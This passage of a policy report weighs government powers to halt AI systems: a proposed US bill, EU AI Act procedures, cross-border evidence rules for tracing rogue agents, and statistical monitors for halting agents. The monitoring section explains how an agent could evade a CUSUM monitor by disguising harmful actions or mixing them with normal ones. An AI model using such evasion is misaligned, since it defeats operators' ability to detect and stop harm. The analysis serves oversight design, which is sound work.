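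A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. A company that files at the last moment could therefore wait seven days without being given any reasons. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it, so a company could face the same uncertainty that Anthropic did in June.

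### Related proposals in Congress and California

H.R. 9917 was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Feldgoise and colleagues link to two other bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one by Representative Kean in the House. Each has to pass both chambers before it could give anyone a new power.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September that revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, as Kuang notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). That bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. The new order doesn't yet require a shutoff, but in it Newsom asks experts to consider one, along with independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

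Newsom named four advisers five days later, including the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), one proposal would place independent reviewers inside AI companies to check their safety tests. This could speed up a suspension order, because a reviewer who already knows the system would need less time to judge a warning about it.

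### The EU's procedure for risky systems

The EU AI Act requires more review before a system has to stop. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority (the type of regulator that also removes unsafe products from sale) evaluates an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system.

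The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority makes its demand. With the 15 days for correction, five weeks can pass between the end of the evaluation and a ban. The authority can shorten the correction period and skip the response period in urgent cases.

A provisional ban covers only one country at first, so an agent that works online could keep serving customers in the other 26 member states while the ban is under review. Those states and the European Commission have three months to object, and the ban counts as justified if none of them does. If one does, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation, the deadlines are 30 and 60 days.

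Two further articles cover cases this procedure would miss. Article 80 lets the authority overrule a company that has classified its own system as not high-risk. Article 82 lets it demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. American officials had no comparable power in June, when they objected to a model whose release broke no specific safety rule.

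These procedures apply to AI systems, such as hiring tools. For general-purpose models like Fable 5, Article 93 gives the Commission its own power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a dialogue with the provider.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have had emergency powers for decades, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 is a useful test of how quickly they use them. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the plane's nose down.

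China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in March 2019, and the EU followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA reversed its position on 13 March after refined satellite data showed that the two crashed aircraft had flown similar paths and investigators found new evidence in the wreckage. Its emergency order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could finish their flights because ordering them down would have created a new danger.

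The FAA already had the legal power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did so only 135 days after the first crash and about three and a half days after the second. Between the crashes, it told pilots how to respond to the fault and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A House committee made that estimate public in December 2019. Most of the delay came from deciding whether the evidence was strong enough, so a clearer statute would not have removed it.

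The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after issuing it. US airlines resumed passenger flights on the aircraft on 29 December, after the required modifications and pilot training. Boeing had to redesign the software, and the FAA published the proposed changes for public comment before accepting them. Airlines lost the use of their aircraft for far longer than Anthropic lost its models, but they could see which changes the regulator required.

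| Power | Trigger | Speed | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Officials see a national security risk | About a day from the warning to the letter | Amazon's report and an unpublished assessment | None before it took effect |
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | A covered incident has occurred | No fixed limit | The department's finding, which it reports to Congress | Answer within five days of a request, petition to a court within 60 days |
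| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Weeks, or less if urgent | The authority's evaluation | Usually a hearing first, then other countries and the Commission |
| FAA emergency order, March 2019 | Emergency affecting air safety | Three and a half days after the second crash | Wreckage and satellite data | FAA proceeding afterwards, petition to a court within 60 days |

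The June letter was the fastest of the orders that governments have issued in these cases, and the one with the least public evidence to support it. The FAA waited for physical evidence that two accidents had a common cause, which is a sensible standard for a regulator but meant that its order came too late for the passengers on the second flight. An AI regulator would often have to choose between risking an unjustified order and risking a late one, with less evidence than the FAA had.

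### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of AI incidents. The study began with about 1,400 recorded cases of harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified each case separately, following a protocol Perez fixed in advance, and the final analysis included 1,213 incidents.

Where nobody had stopped the system, the models also judged whether anyone could have stopped it and what had prevented them. Perez uses these judgements to distinguish cases that lacked clear authority from cases that lacked technical means, and places most cases involving agents in the second group.

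Using language models as coders is a weakness. Fixing the protocol beforehand keeps a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the result, and using models from two laboratories reduces the chance that one model's quirks determine the result. But models from different laboratories can still make the same mistakes, which Ghanem's formula allows for. The coders must also judge whether a stop that never happened "would have been possible", and an incident record may contain too little technical detail to support that judgement.

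Another problem with the 80% figure is that it covers only recorded harmful incidents. If an engineer stops an agent before it does any damage, there may be no incident to record, so the figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems. The contrast between missing authority and missing technology is more informative, because it suggests that legal power alone would not be enough for agents. Companies must also have a working way to stop them, so a bill such as H.R. 9917 needs both parts.

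Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what the company must preserve, or when the system may run again.

### The case for a standing power

The strongest reason to give a government this power is that the company running a system bears most of the losses from stopping it, while much of the harm falls on other people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies have weak incentives to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. A company that shuts down first could lose its customers to a competitor.

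A statute could also make the government's behaviour more predictable. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States already has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. Anthropic, which received the June order and objected to it, makes a similar point. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

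Supporters of H.R. 9917 add that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. The endorsements in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, include the claim that companies able to stop their agents will win customers that others can't. If this were entirely true, companies would hardly need a law to make them build that ability. The better argument is that a company that has already built and tested its shutdown, and knows which official may order it, can skip most of the time-consuming work in an emergency.

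### Vague triggers

Critics object that officials would have to decide what counts as an emergency while one was happening. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it is still unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The triggers in H.R. 9917 support their point, since the last one could cover both a disaster and a trivial bug.

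More precise triggers are possible. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. A government shouldn't simply adopt a scale that the companies wrote for themselves, but it could use the same criteria and have CAISI do the scoring.

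No list of grounds for an emergency order will cover every case, and one that is too precise could stop officials from acting on a new kind of danger. Mowshowitz would give the government some deference when it asserts an emergency, as long as it has a good reason. That seems right for the first few days, when the evidence is thin. It is much less convincing after two weeks, when officials have had time to examine the system and explain the order.

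### Political misuse

The June case gives critics good reason to worry about this. The administration had already been fighting Anthropic over the military's use of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude at the company, which is not a technical standard.

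One reply is that the lack of a statute didn't stop officials from acting through a confidential letter, with no published findings and no outside review. H.R. 9917 would at least require a specific incident, consultation with two other senior officials, a report to Congress and a route to court.

These safeguards are weaker than they sound because all three officials work for the same president and the department would review its own order. The bill also leaves the export-control route open. Unless Congress limits that older power as well, a government that couldn't show a covered incident could send another "is informed" letter, as it did in June.

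### Disruption and the security of the switch

A shutdown also hurts people who depend on the system. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Withdrawing Mythos 5 also weakened organisations that were using it to defend themselves. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss affected the cyber capabilities of American allies.

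Defenders of a shutdown power reply that an order needn't be all or nothing, and H.R. 9917 requires proportionate action. In June, for example, officials could have asked Anthropic to send every request about software security to a weaker model until the new classifier was ready. The disputed requests looked much like ordinary programming, so a filter broad enough to catch them all would still have blocked a lot of harmless work. But hospitals could have kept using Fable 5 for other tasks.

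Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a narrow measure may not be enough when an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Officials might then need to order several broader halts at once, which would cause more disruption and involve coordinating more organisations. The law should therefore permit a complete shutdown but require officials to explain why a smaller step would fail.

Attackers could target a mandatory kill switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that such switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure, and compares the bill to a failed American plan in the 1990s to put a chip in telephones that would let the government decode calls. If a power company relied on an AI system, an intruder who obtained the shutdown command could cause an outage without attacking the company.

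The comparison is only partly fair, because H.R. 9917 wouldn't give the government a key. The company would still control the shutdown and carry it out when ordered, and any company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The risk grows if the law leads companies to build one central command that stops everything. Requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown would make theft harder and add a few minutes, which matters little when the order has taken a day.

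Foreign users have the least protection. H.R. 9917 lets only the company that receives an order ask for reconsideration or use the bill's procedure for going to court. A British hospital that lost its AI system would therefore have to rely on the American company to appeal. After the June suspension, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can shut it off.

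## Getting evidence from another country

A government can order a company on its own territory to withdraw a model, but usually not a company abroad. If an agent attacks a firm in one country from a rented server in another, the victim's police generally can't order the hosting company to say who rented the server, so they have to ask the other country's authorities. The traditional way is mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence or take legal steps for it. MLA often takes longer than the hosting company keeps its logs.

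### The route of a request

The details vary by country, but a typical request for a provider's records makes these stops:

| Stop | What happens there | Where time is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Describes the crime, the account, the period and the data needed | Finding the right provider, translating the request |
| Central authority at home, often in the justice ministry | Checks that the request is complete and which treaty covers it | Weak drafts go back to the investigator |
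| Foreign ministries | Forward the request if no treaty lets the central authorities write to each other directly | Extra handling |
| Central authority abroad | Checks whether the act is also a crime there and whether the case is political | Queues, and questions that travel back along the whole route |
| Local prosecutor and court | Decide whether the facts justify a disclosure order under local law | The request may not contain the facts that local law requires |
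| Service provider | Checks the order and looks for the data | The data may be incomplete or gone |
| The way back | Officials check the data and certify it for use in court | A partial answer can mean a second request |

According to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Follow up to the Assessment Report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017), Armenia, for example, requires a court decision from the requesting country, or confirmation that the country's law doesn't require one, before its own court orders the disclosure of stored data. If no treaty applies, Armenia also requires a written promise of reciprocity. A request for a named person's bank records must include a document charging that person with an offence. This is a problem when investigators need the records to find out who ran the agent.

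Armenia says it normally completes requests within two months and handles urgent ones immediately. Most countries seem to be slower.

### Six to 24 months

The best-known estimate of how long countries take to answer requests for evidence from another country comes from the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014). The committee represents the states that have joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on computer crime. It collected questionnaire replies and comments from 42 states between February 2013 and November 2014, and concluded that response times of six to 24 months appeared to be the norm. Most states had no statistics on such requests, so the range reflects officials' experience rather than a measured sample. A review group set up by President Obama reported in December 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months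 on average, which is within that range.

Both figures are more than a decade old. More recently, Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, surveyed police and judicial authorities about 2024 for their *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). Among the judicial respondents, 73% named the length of the procedure as one of their three main problems with countries outside the EU. Slowness is still a common complaint, but this result doesn't show how many months a request takes.

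Within the EU, most countries use a simplified request called the European Investigation Order. It gives the receiving authority 30 days to accept the request and another 90 to carry it out. A quarter of the respondents complained that authorities missed these deadlines.

In the same survey, 41% said they had found that data was already gone by the time they submitted a request. Another 43% had made no such requests that year, so the share among those who had is much higher:

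41% ÷ (100% − 43%) ≈ 72%

The sample is small, with 63 responses, and people who have lost evidence may be more inclined to answer. But the question was about data that had disappeared before the request was sent, so faster handling abroad would not have saved it. Either noticing the crime, finding the provider and drafting the request had taken too long, or the provider had kept the data only briefly.

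### Preserving data before asking for it

The Budapest Convention lets investigators get data preserved without waiting for mutual legal assistance (MLA). Under Article 29, one state can ask another to have a provider preserve specific stored data. The provider keeps the data but doesn't hand it over. Every member state has a contact point on duty around the clock for urgent requests.

Preservation must last at least 60 days to give the requesting state time to submit its MLA request. Once that request arrives, the other state must keep preserving the data until it decides on the request. The convention sets no deadline in hours for preserving the data, and practice varies. Albania reported that it can renew preservation for 90 days at a time. Armenia's contact point handles only police intelligence and passes anything that requires an investigative step to other authorities.

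### Ten days or eight hours

In the EU, a prosecutor or judge in one country can now send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The e-Evidence Regulation, which introduced these orders, has applied since 18 August 2026. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, explains the two kinds:

- A production order requires the provider to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.
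- A preservation order requires it to save data without undue delay and keep it for 60 days. Authorities can extend this by 30 days, and the data stays safe if they follow up with a request to produce it.

An emergency means an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure. An agent interfering with a power grid would qualify, but one copying a software company's source code probably wouldn't.

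The Regulation covers companies outside the EU if they have a significant number of users in the EU or target its market, wherever they store the data. It therefore reaches many cloud hosts and probably the large AI companies. Countries must be able to fine a provider 2% of its worldwide turnover for defying an enforceable order. Financial services are exempt, so investigators still need the older procedures to find out from a bank who paid for the agent's server.

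Article 2 of the Regulation, in the text published by EU Monitor, also limits these orders to criminal proceedings and to carrying out certain sentences. Hacking offences usually require intent, so if an AI agent breaks into a company's systems because of a design fault, there may be no crime to investigate. A safety regulator investigating what went wrong can't use the Regulation to get the logs.

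Judge-Raza warns that the US Stored Communications Act may forbid an American provider to disclose the contents of communications, even if the European order is valid. It is unclear whether this 1986 law protects an agent's instructions and outputs. A provider can object to the order by citing the Act, and investigators would then probably have to go back to using MLA. Preserving the data is less of a problem because it doesn't require disclosure.

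The system has started unevenly across the EU. Germany's implementing law took effect on the first day, and authorities had begun to issue orders by 25 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Lassalle (2026) reports in *E-evidence* that France had still not put the system into operation on 13 October, although EU countries were supposed to pass the necessary laws by February. Loupia (2026), in *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques*, reports that French magistrates were pressing their government for a tool that German and Italian judges already had.

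Denmark is outside the Regulation. A police officer who answered the SIRIUS survey feared that providers would now give less priority to the voluntary requests that Denmark relies on. Early accounts mostly cover which countries and companies are ready, so it is too soon to say how often providers meet the ten-day deadline.

### Routes beyond the EU

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address. If the provider hasn't answered after 30 days, the investigators can turn to its government. For traffic data, which shows who connected to what and when, the provider's government should try to serve an order within 45 days, and the provider then has up to 45 more days to comply. In emergencies, the contact points can obtain stored data without a prior mutual legal assistance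 request. Europol and Eurojust note that the protocol's deadlines and enforcement are weaker than those in the EU.

The United States has made bilateral agreements under its CLOUD Act of 2018 that remove legal barriers to requesting data directly from providers. A British court, for example, can order an American provider to produce data, and British law normally gives the provider seven days to comply. The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had sent more than 20,000 requests in two years, nearly all to intercept live communications. But Britain may not use the agreement to target Americans or anyone in the United States, so if the agent's operator might be American, British police have to use mutual legal assistance (MLA) instead.

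The UN cybercrime convention would extend preservation requests, round-the-clock contacts and mutual legal assistance to many states outside the Budapest Convention. Countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

| Route | Status in 2026 | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation under the Budapest Convention | In force since 2004 | No fixed time to act, then at least 60 days of storage |
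| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applies since 18 August, but not yet usable everywhere | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |
| Second Additional Protocol | Not in force in July, though Eurojust's president expected it in August | 30 days for subscriber data, up to 90 for traffic data |
| CLOUD Act agreements | In force with Britain since 2022 and Australia since 2024 | Set by the order, normally seven days for a British one |
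| UN cybercrime convention | Still listed by Europol and Eurojust in July as a future instrument | At least 60 days of storage |

### When the logs disappear after 30 days

Suppose that on day 0 an AI agent breaks into a firm in country C. The agent runs on a rented server in country B, and its operator is in country A. The hosting company in B deletes each log entry after 30 days. The firm notices the break-in on day 11, the median detection time in Mandiant's figures for 2024. The police in C are ready to act on day 12, which leaves them 18 days before the first log entries from the break-in are deleted.

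| What the police in C do on day 12 | When the logs are safe | When the police can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Send only an MLA request | Probably too late | After six to 24 months, if anything is left |
| Ask B's contact point for preservation, then send an MLA request | Day 15, if preservation takes three days | Six to 24 months after the request |
| Send an e-Evidence production order | About day 12, because the provider must save the data on receipt | By day 22 |
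| Rely only on the Second Protocol's procedure for traffic data | Too late if B needs the full 45 days to serve the order | By day 102, if anything is left |

The e-Evidence order works only if C takes part in the Regulation and the hosting company has an office or representative in a participating country. Otherwise, C's best choice is to have the logs preserved first. B then keeps them until at least day 75, and C must submit its MLA request by that date. C doesn't need an answer by then, because B must keep preserving the logs until it decides on the request, even if that takes two years.

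It makes sense to save logs quickly, because deletion is irreversible and saving the wrong logs does little harm. If they turn out to be irrelevant, the provider has only used some storage space and can delete them. Disclosure should be reviewed more slowly, because it can't be undone once a foreign investigator has read a private message. The American law professor Orin Kerr argues that even preservation is a seizure that needs justification, because the user can no longer delete the data. That is a fair reason to limit preservation to specific accounts and periods, but not to delay it until after a full review.

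A late request can still preserve part of the record. By day 35, the hosting company would have deleted the entries from the first five days, which probably include the break-in, but would still have the later ones. If the agent was active for weeks, each further day of delay loses another day of entries.

The police also need the operator's records in A. The server logs may show only that the agent's instructions came from a network there. If C learns this from an MLA reply a year later, the records in A may be gone. Under Article 30 of the Budapest Convention, if B finds while preserving traffic data that a provider in another country helped carry the communication, it must quickly give C enough information to identify that provider. C can then send a preservation request to A.

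If each country needs five days to preserve its logs and identify the next provider, B would finish on day 17, A on day 22 and a third country on day 27. A fourth would finish on day 32, after the earliest entries had disappeared. An operator can therefore make even the fast procedure too slow to save those entries by routing an agent through several countries.

Besides connection logs, investigators of an AI agent may need its instructions, its record of tool calls, its stored memory and the exact version of the model. A request for "account records" could miss most of these, and a temporary server may disappear when the agent finishes its task. Handsche (2026), in *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*, warns network operators of similar problems with ordinary data, such as logs that someone could have altered or a screenshot in place of the original record. A court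 must be able to confirm where the data came from and that nobody has changed it.

A preservation order cannot recover data that a provider never stored. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would give the police in C ample time to request preservation, but it would barely be long enough for the fastest replies in the Council of Europe's range.

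### Why some of the delay protects people

Mutual legal assistance takes time partly because it includes checks that protect people under investigation. The main one is dual criminality, the requirement that the act be a crime in both countries. Without it, a government could use a foreign provider to identify someone whose post is illegal in that government's country but legal in the provider's. This is a realistic worry because the Philippines, Portugal, Slovakia and Turkey told the Cybercrime Convention Committee that their requests for data included defamation or libel cases.

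A local judge can also protect legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. AI agents make this harder because a single log can contain a lot of unrelated material. If a law firm's agent goes wrong while sorting email, its log may include confidential letters from dozens of clients. Someone has to remove these before the evidence goes abroad, which takes time.

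Political prosecutions are the most serious concern. Civil-liberties groups have criticised the UN convention because states can use it to collect electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and some governments punish dissent that severely. The convention lets a state refuse help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the other state is prosecuting someone for their political opinions. But an official with a few hours to answer may not recognise such a case, especially when the requesting state describes a critic as a fraudster or terrorist.

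The e-Evidence Regulation keeps some of these checks. For sensitive data such as message contents, investigators must usually notify the authorities in the provider's country, who can refuse on grounds such as media freedom or fundamental rights (EUbusiness, *EU cross-border crime investigations to speed up*, 2023). Investigators don't have to notify them if the suspect lives in the investigators' country and committed the offence there.

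In an emergency, the provider hands over the data within eight hours, and the notified authority has 96 hours to object. If it objects, the investigators may have to delete the data or limit how they use it. This can keep the data out of a trial, but the investigators will still know what they learned from it.

### Forged emergency requests

Fast disclosure also attracts impostors. Many providers voluntarily give data to police who report a danger to life, without waiting for a court order. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. In November 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government email accounts. A forged request can pass a provider's first check if it comes from a real police address.

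The volume of emergency requests makes it difficult to check them carefully. The companies in the SIRIUS sample, which include Google, Meta and TikTok, received 28,608 emergency requests from EU authorities in 2024, or about 78 a day. That was 32% more than the year before.

The EU is building a secure system for e-Evidence orders, which should make them much harder to forge than emails. But the deadlines apply even where the system isn't finished. Until it is, authorities may use the most appropriate alternative, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*. Providers may therefore get real orders through unfamiliar channels while they are still learning what a real order looks like. They can check an order by phoning the prosecutor's office on a number they have looked up independently, which takes a few minutes of the eight hours. If they preserve the data before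 calling, the check won't cause a genuine request to fail.

### The investigators' reply

Investigators answer that slow procedures don't guarantee careful review, because people find ways around them. In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee estimated that police informally shared information 10 to 50 times as often as states used mutual legal assistance (MLA). Officers also went straight to foreign companies and often abandoned investigations. In the SIRIUS survey, 57% of EU police respondents said they most often used direct, voluntary requests, compared with 14% for MLA.

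When police make a voluntary request, the provider's staff decide whether to disclose the data, and often no judge in the provider's country sees the case. A binding order with a deadline and a right to object can protect users better than a strict treaty that police avoid by making voluntary requests. Lost evidence can also hurt innocent people. If a company's AI agent carried out an attack because of a forged instruction, logs in another country may be the only proof that the company didn't order it.

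These are good arguments for replacing informal requests with regulated orders, but they don't show that every kind of data must be released equally fast. A customer's name reveals much less than a year of an agent's correspondence. A country could release the name within days and let a judge take longer over the correspondence, provided someone has preserved both.

### Evidence seldom stops an agent

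Even the fastest of these orders would do little against an agent that is still active. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, agents would take about 1,300 actions before the eight-hour deadline for an emergency order and 39,000 before the ten-day deadline for an ordinary one. A production order also gives no power to switch anything off, so a hosting company could comply fully and still leave the server running.

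The procedures mainly provide accountability. The records can show who ran the agent, what instructions it had and whether the operator ignored warnings. A court needs such proof to convict someone, and a victim may need it to win compensation. When the operator is unknown, the records can also show whom to ask to stop the agent, as the two companies' shared evidence eventually did in the Hugging Face case.

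To stop an agent on a foreign server, the victim can ask the hosting company to suspend the server under its terms of service. Police can also alert their colleagues in the other country, who may open their own case and use their domestic powers. Article 26 of the Budapest Convention allows police to pass on such information without waiting for a request. France told the Cybercrime Convention Committee that tips about infected computers let police contact internet providers, which then warn their customers. Germany reported sharing information this way every day, but eleven states, including France and Japan, had rarely or never used Article 26 or had no experience with it.

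## The cost of intervening wrongly and how to limit it

Proof of what an agent did often arrives months after someone had to decide whether to stop it. Anyone who acts sooner will sometimes cause a false halt, an intervention against activity that was harmless. Waiting for more evidence makes false halts rarer but gives a harmful agent more time. For automatic monitors, statisticians have worked out roughly the best compromise between the two risks. Some of the most damaging mistakes, though, come from faults in the intervention itself, such as a security update that crashes the computers it is meant to protect.

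### How much evidence to wait for

The theory is called quickest change detection. A monitor follows a series of observations, here an agent's actions, and tries to recognise as soon as possible that they have changed from normal to harmful. The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It has three steps:

1. The monitor scores each action by how much more common it is in harmful behaviour than in normal behaviour, using the natural logarithm of the ratio. If contacting an unlisted server is eight times as common in harmful behaviour, it scores ln 8 ≈ 2.1. An action that is half as common scores −0.7.
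2. The monitor adds the score to a running total. The total never falls below zero, so an agent can't build up credit through months of good behaviour.
3. When the total reaches a threshold h, the monitor halts the agent.

If a harmful action scores D on average, the monitor needs about h/D such actions to reach the threshold h and detect the harm, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives. Normal actions can also push the total over the threshold by chance, but *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that these false halts come on average at least e^h actions apart. Raising h by one therefore adds only about 1/D actions to the delay, while the guaranteed average gap between false halts becomes about 2.7 times as long. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false halts are very rare, according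 to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of a false halt, p the chance per action that harm begins, and L the loss from each harmful action. The average cost per action is then approximately:

C/e^h + pLh/D

The first term is the cost of false halts and the second is the cost of slow detection. If h rises slightly, the first term falls at a rate of C/e^h and the second rises at a rate of pL/D. The total is lowest where these two rates are equal, which gives:

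h = ln(CD/(pL))

Suppose a false halt costs $100,000, a harmful action scores 0.5 on average, harm begins once in 100,000 actions, and each harmful action costs $1,000. The best threshold is then ln(5,000,000), or about 15.4. The table shows how the threshold changes when one of these figures changes.

| Case | Best threshold | Actions before the halt | Loss before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15.4 | 31 | $31,000 |
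| False halts cost $10,000 | 13.1 | 26 | $26,000 |
| Harmful actions score 1 on average | 16.1 | 16 | $16,000 |
| Harm begins once in 10 million actions | 20.0 | 40 | $40,000 |
| Harmful actions score 0.05 on average | 13.1 | 262 | $262,000 |

Better evidence shortens the delay much more than reducing the losses from false halts does. Doubling the evidence per action shortens the delay by 15 actions, while cutting the losses from a false halt to a tenth shortens it by five. The delay also depends little on how often harm begins, which helps because a company can rarely estimate that rate well. An error of a factor of 100 in that estimate changes the delay by only nine actions.

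With the original figures, there are about 50 genuine halts for every false one. At ten actions a second, the monitor stops a harmful agent after about three seconds. Waiting ten minutes for a person to confirm the halt would let the agent take another 6,000 actions and cause another $6 million in losses. Preventing a false halt would save $100,000, so confirmation would pay for itself only if there were more than 60 false halts for every genuine one. It makes more sense for the monitor to halt the agent immediately and for the person to spend the ten minutes deciding whether to restart it.

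### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that harm begins suddenly and continues unchanged until the halt, and that each action is independent of earlier ones. It also assumes that the monitor has accurate figures for how common each action is in normal and in harmful behaviour. Companies can measure normal behaviour from their logs, but they have few examples of serious misbehaviour, and future cases may be of kinds they haven't seen.

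Using an average for the gap between false halts is less of a problem. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the gaps roughly follow an exponential distribution, which the average describes completely. But companies should convert the average into hours or days before judging it. At ten actions a second, a gap of five million actions lasts less than six days.

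The evidence each observation provides depends heavily on what the monitor can measure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to the moment when a language model starts making things up. Using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates D at about 3.5, seven times the figure in the example. If the monitor is allowed about one false alarm per hundred tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. But that rate would mean several false alarms a page, far too many for a system that halts an agent each time.

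The formula also treats losses as building up action by action, so it doesn't apply when a single action does all the damage.

The most important assumption is that the agent doesn't adapt to the monitor. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the detection delay is inversely proportional to the evidence per observation, so faint changes take a long time to detect. An agent that knows roughly what the monitor looks for can make its harmful actions resemble ordinary work, as in the last row of the table. It can also mix harmful actions with normal ones. If a normal action lowers the monitor's total by as much as a harmful one raises it, an agent that takes two normal actions for each harmful one will keep the total near zero and may continue almost indefinitely. Lorden's worst case covers the timing of the change and the actions before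 it, but not an opponent who chooses the actions after it.

A daily cap on payments still works against an agent that disguises its payments, because disguising them doesn't make them smaller. The company can also hide some of the monitor's rules from its agents.

The formula covers only false halts that happen by chance, to one agent at a time. A bug in the monitoring software can halt every agent at once, and a company's staff can't restart thousands of agents as quickly as one.

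### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's sensor software looks for signs of intruders on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows sensors new instructions for observing possible attack techniques. The instructions made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew them after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of those devices ran important services.

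CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of instruction that had 21 fields, when the sensor supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every earlier instruction accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the instructions sent on 19 July required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer failed. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the instruction because it was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values.

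CrowdStrike sent that morning's instructions through a channel built for speed, although it was not reacting to an emergency. When the company changed the sensor software itself, it installed the new version on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and only then offered it to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Instructions sent through the fast channel skipped all of these stages. The ones sent that morning only gathered information and could easily have waited a few hours.

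Withdrawing the faulty update after little over an hour protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so an affected machine could crash again each time it started, and staff had to repair many machines by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by the end of 29 July, more than ten days after the update's release.

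### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out dangerous requests. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw could let an attacker run commands on a website's server. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the company had a rule in place against such attacks by 2 December. On 5 December, it was extending that protection so that its filter could examine larger requests.

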